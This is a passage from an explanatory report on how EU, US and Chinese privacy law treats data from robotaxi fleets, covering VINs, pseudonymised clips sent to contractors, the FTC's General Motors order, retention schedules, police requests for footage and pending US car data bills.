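If the wholesalers could link VINs to people, the VINs would be personal data for the wholesalers and, indirectly, for Scania when it supplied them. The court left it to the German court to decide whether the wholesalers could make that link. It also ruled that EU law obliges carmakers to give VINs to independent businesses such as parts dealers. But another EU law forbids crash recorders from storing a full VIN.

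The court added that a VIN is not personal data for the manufacturer when the vehicle doesn't belong to a natural person. However, the court was considering owners, not passengers. A robotaxi's registration certificate identifies only a company, but anyone with the example fleet's trip history can use a VIN and a time to find the rider. By the same reasoning, the VIN is personal data for anyone who has that history.

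### Coded data in a contractor's hands

In 2025 the court considered whether coded data is still personal data for a contractor that doesn't have the key. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU agency that deals with failing banks, had asked former shareholders and creditors of Banco Popular to comment on whether they should receive compensation. It gave 1,104 of the comments to the consultancy Deloitte, labelled with codes that only the SRB could link to names. Some commenters complained that the SRB had never told them Deloitte would receive their data. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, agreed with them.

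The case concerned a separate law for EU institutions, but the court interprets its definition of personal data the same way as the GDPR's. According to the judgment, as reproduced by the legal research site Lexploria, the comments remained personal data for the SRB because it had the key. They might not be personal data for Deloitte if it could neither undo the coding nor identify the commenters in another way, such as by cross-checking the comments with other information.

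The EDPS (2025) had called it "wholly artificial" to separate the SRB's perspective from Deloitte's, since both were using the data for the same purpose. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, warned that companies could escape the law by passing data to someone without the key. The court replied that the data would count as personal again if it went to a third party that could identify people. This closes the legal gap, but a contractor that believes its data is anonymous may not check what the next recipient can do with it.

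In its *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), the Court of Justice of the EU also held that the SRB's duty to tell people about Deloitte applied when it collected the data, whether or not the comments would be personal data for Deloitte. A robotaxi operator therefore can't avoid telling riders about its labelling contractors by blurring the clips first. The court sent the case back to the lower court.

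The Board's draft guidelines on pseudonymisation treat coded data as personal even when someone else holds the key. They date from January 2025, eight months before the ruling, so an operator should not rely on them for this point.

The definition of personal data may also change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package that *Explaining Digital Omnibus* (Rijo, 2026) describes as an attempt to cut businesses' compliance costs. Under the proposal, information would not be personal data for a company that could not identify the person, even if someone else could. The company could also disregard whether a later recipient might be able to identify the person, which goes further than the court did.

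The national governments did not accept this. In October 2026 they agreed to keep the existing definition and add standards for pseudonymisation, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. They still have to agree a text with the European Parliament, whose members have proposed more than 1,000 amendments, according to *Data Privacy Ranking* by the campaign site GDPR-OMNIBUS. Until a new law takes effect, the 2025 ruling is the better guide.

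### American tests and the General Motors order

The US has no general federal privacy law like the GDPR. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which acts against unfair and deceptive business practices, set out a test for de-identified data in a 2012 report. A company must take reasonable steps to de-identify the data, promise publicly not to re-identify it, and require the same of recipients by contract. California's Consumer Privacy Act uses nearly the same conditions and applies them to information that can't reasonably be linked to a particular consumer. Under both tests, whether data counts as de-identified therefore depends on promises as well as on what the data contains.

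The FTC's order against General Motors (GM) is stricter about vehicle codes. According to the FTC, GM used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar Smart Driver feature and sold precise location and driving data from millions of vehicles without drivers' consent. GM settled without admitting or denying the allegations, and the FTC finalized the order in January 2026. For five years, GM may not give this data to consumer reporting agencies, which compile the reports that insurers and lenders use. The order's other duties last 20 years.

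Under the FTC's *Decision and Order*, data does not count as de-identified if it is linked to a VIN, to another code that leads back to a VIN, or to the address where the car is garaged. The order also requires GM to have technical safeguards and internal rules against re-identification, and bars GM from attempting it. Read literally, that ban would stop GM from testing its de-identification by trying to re-identify the data. California's law makes an exception for such tests.

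Under the order, a location also counts as coarse rather than precise if it shows only an area such as a ZIP code or a census block with a radius of at least 1,850 feet (564 metres). A circle with that radius covers one square kilometre, which is about the area of the example fleet's one-kilometre cells and four times the area of its 500-metre cells.

These limits apply mainly to selling data, not to fleet learning. GM normally needs a driver's consent to collect or use data on location or hard braking. It doesn't need consent if the purpose is to improve its products or make them safer, as long as it gives third parties only de-identified data. A labelling contractor that works solely on GM's instructions does not count as a third party, so GM could send it identifiable records. The order also excludes vehicles sold to fleets and businesses. It would not bind a robotaxi operator, though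 its definitions show how the FTC might judge one.

### China's rules on faces and plates

China's rules on vehicle data, in force since October 2021, encourage companies to process data inside the vehicle and to collect none by default. If a car films people outside for safety reasons and the company can't get their consent, the company must anonymise the images before sending them out of the car. It can do this by deleting images that identify people or by obscuring their faces.

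The rules also classify outside video containing faces or number plates as "important data", which companies must store in China and may send abroad only after a security assessment. The category also covers data on the flow of people and vehicles around sensitive places such as military sites. Part of the aim is national security, so a file can be restricted even if it reveals nothing about any one person.

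### Three sets of records from the example fleet

Suppose the example fleet's operator keeps its raw clips and trip history. It sends a contractor copies of the clips with faces and plates blurred and the sound, times, coordinates and vehicle codes removed. It also publishes the number of hard stops at each junction over 90 days, with noise added to the counts. The table applies the tests to each of these datasets, using the GM order as a guide even though it would not bind the operator.

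| Records | EU | US | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw clips at the operator | Personal data | Not de-identified | The operator should have obscured bystanders' faces before upload |
| Blurred clips at the contractor | Personal data for the operator, possibly not for the contractor | Probably de-identified in California; not under the GM definition if a clip number leads back to a VIN | Allowed if the blurring worked |
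| Junction counts on a public site | Almost certainly anonymous | Aggregate data in California | Not personal, but perhaps restricted near sensitive sites |

The two tests differ most on the blurred clips. The operator will want a number on each clip so it can match the contractor's labels to the original. Under the 2025 ruling, the number does not necessarily make the clip personal data for a contractor that can't look it up. Under the GM definition, the clip is not de-identified if the number leads to a VIN, even if only the operator can make the link. A number that leads only to the blurred copy would satisfy both tests better, but then engineers could not easily get back to the original clip.

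At a 1% miss rate, blurring still leaves someone recognisable in up to 40 of the 400 daily clips. Those clips are hard to call anonymous in the contractor's hands, because its staff might recognise a neighbour. The operator doesn't know which clips they are, so it should treat the whole batch as personal data. Under California's requirement of "reasonable" measures, the operator could more easily argue that a few mistakes are acceptable.

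The junction counts are easier to judge. California treats statistics about groups of people as a separate category, so the operator can publish them on a public website without a contract with its readers. In Europe, the operator has to consider what any reader might know. In a 2024 case about a press release that did not name its subject, the Court of Justice looked at whether the public could identify the person with help from the internet. A count of about 36 hard stops would not help a reader identify anyone, but a table showing one injured wheelchair user at a junction might if a local newspaper had covered the crash.

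None of these tests sets a value of epsilon. An operator that uses differential privacy still has to explain why its noise is sufficient.

### Why a cleaned copy is not enough

Suppose the operator adds a blurred copy of the 08:14 clip to its training set but keeps the original. The road, the parked cars and the pedestrian's coat look the same in both, so image-matching software could easily pair them. The original has the rider's account code and shows the pedestrian's face, so the copy remains personal data for the operator, no matter how well it would protect people if it were the only version.

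Most people who want to identify the rider would not need the cleaned copy. A dishonest employee or a thief would look for the original log, and a court would order the operator to produce it. The cleaned copy reduces the harm a contractor can do, but how much everyone else can find depends on how long the operator keeps the originals.

| Raw clips kept for | Clips held | Bystander appearances | Clips of one commuter, on average |
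|---|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 12,000 | 120,000 | 0.4 |
| 1 year | 146,000 | 1.46 million | 5 |
| 5 years | 730,000 | 7.3 million | 25 |

If the operator deletes the originals after 30 days, engineers can't go back to relabel a clip when they discover a new kind of mistake, and an investigator may need the original of a crash. The operator could keep crash recordings for longer in a separate, restricted store and delete recordings of ordinary hard stops. The trip history also needs a limit, because it works as a key to the clips.

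### When the police become involved

In July 2026, police in San Mateo, California, detained two 15-year-olds in a Waymo robotaxi. Police alleged that the teenagers were drinking alcohol and shooting toy guns from the car, according to *Waymo called the cops on teen riders, raising privacy concerns* (Neuman, 2026). Waymo's systems detected the behaviour, and the company disabled the car and contacted the police.

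A police spokesperson said officers had received a call about a "firearm" being shot from a moving vehicle. Police released the teenagers to their parents without arresting them, but said charges could depend on the video from inside the car. Waymo did not respond to NPR's questions.

There are good reasons to report what looks like gunfire from a car. Schneier told NPR that Waymo has a compelling interest in protecting its vehicles, and compared its cameras to a taxi driver looking in the mirror. Alessandro Acquisti, an MIT professor, said that carriers may already have legal duties to report some dangers. He was more worried that companies could use such duties as a pretext to collect identifiable data indiscriminately and keep it for unspecified purposes.

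In November, Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana said the company considers giving police access to footage only after a formal legal request, such as a search warrant or court order. Waymo reviews the scope of each request before deciding what to release, according to EconoTimes' *Waymo Says It Considers Footage Requests Through Formal Legal Process*. This policy covers requests from the police, but in San Mateo Waymo called them itself, which a rider could not have predicted from the policy alone.

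Waymo's parent company, Alphabet, also owns Google, which received nearly 290,000 government requests for user information in the first half of 2025 and disclosed some information in more than 80% of cases. These figures cover all of Google's platforms, including Waymo, so they don't show how often police ask for robotaxi footage. De-identifying the training data would not affect these requests as long as the company could still find the original video.

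### Duties that remain for personal data

An operator whose logs count as personal data can still learn from them, but the GDPR limits how. The operator must tell people what it will use the data for and keep later uses compatible with that purpose. If it collects cabin video to deal with emergencies, for instance, it can't simply sell the video to advertisers. It must also delete or anonymize the data when it no longer needs to identify people.

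The GM order applies similar principles by requiring a retention schedule. GM must list each type of covered data, why it collects it, why it needs to keep it and when it will delete it, and must publish a shorter version. It must set the shortest retention period that serves the purpose, although the exceptions for research and safety give it a lot of discretion. The example fleet's schedule could set 30 days for ordinary raw clips, a longer period for crashes, and a separate date for deleting the trip history.

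Clips can be misused before their deletion date, so the operator also needs to record who opens each one and why. If one labeller and one engineer open each of the 400 daily clips, the record grows by only 800 entries a day, and software can flag any that don't match an assigned task. One member of the public asked the FTC to make GM log each use of data under the order's safety exemption. The FTC (2026) left the order unchanged. Its reply listed suggestions that the order already reflected, but this one was not among them. The operator needs to restrict copying too, because some of the Tesla employees who shared customers' videos may have had a valid reason to open them, and an access record might not have flagged them.

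The GDPR requires a written contract that limits contractors to the operator's instructions. The operator should add a ban on re-identification and a date for returning or deleting the clips. The GM order requires GM to ask third parties that received its data to delete it, and bars GM from sending them more until they confirm receiving the request. They don't have to confirm the deletion itself, so a cautious operator would also ask for that confirmation.

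People can also ask the operator to delete their data. Under the GDPR, an operator that can't tell who is in a clip generally doesn't have to collect more information just to answer such a request. But the operator may be able to find the clip if a pedestrian supplies the place, date and time, as on the forms that Waymo and Uber already provide. The operator can refuse some requests, for example if it needs the recording for a legal claim.

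### Bills on control of car data

Two bills in Congress would give American drivers more control over their car data. One is the Car Privacy Rights Act, which Senator Jeff Merkley reintroduced in October 2026. According to *Merkley Relaunches Effort to Protect Driver's Privacy* (Park, 2026), the bill would limit carmakers to collecting the data they need to provide essential products and services. They could not share a consumer's car data without express consent, or sell data that includes precise locations. Consumers could also opt out of data collection entirely. The effect on fleet learning would depend on whether improving driver-assistance software counts as essential.

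Representative Eric Burlison and Senator Mike Lee reintroduced the Auto Data Privacy and Autonomy Act in December 2025. According to the Office of Rep. Eric Burlison's *Burlison, Lee Reintroduce Legislation to Protect Vehicle Data and Personal Privacy* (2025), manufacturers would need the owner's written consent even to access a vehicle's data. They would also have to let owners see and delete the data, and could disclose it only in narrow circumstances such as emergencies or valid court orders.

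That would make fleet learning opt-in for private cars. A robotaxi's owner is usually its operator, so the bill would give the operator more control over the carmaker without giving riders or pedestrians any. Richard Ward of AVOA, which supports the bill, said it would protect fleet operators as well as consumers. Neither bill appears to have become law by December 2026. Like the crash-reporting bills, both will lapse in January if Congress doesn't pass them first.

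In a letter to senators working on a highway bill, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy suggested something narrower, a right to drive a "Freedom Car" that is neither automated nor connected. The proposal would bar federal, state, tribal and local authorities from requiring vehicles to have automated driving systems or be able to send data wirelessly. It would have blocked NHTSA's 2017 plan for radio messages between cars.

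Collins (2026) points out in *The ‘Freedom Car’ Aims The Right Idea At The Wrong Villain* that the proposal restricts only governments. Carmakers could still sell only connected cars, and insurers could refuse to cover cars that don't track their drivers. Someone who kept an old, unconnected car would stop its maker from collecting data on their trips, but a passing robotaxi could still film them.
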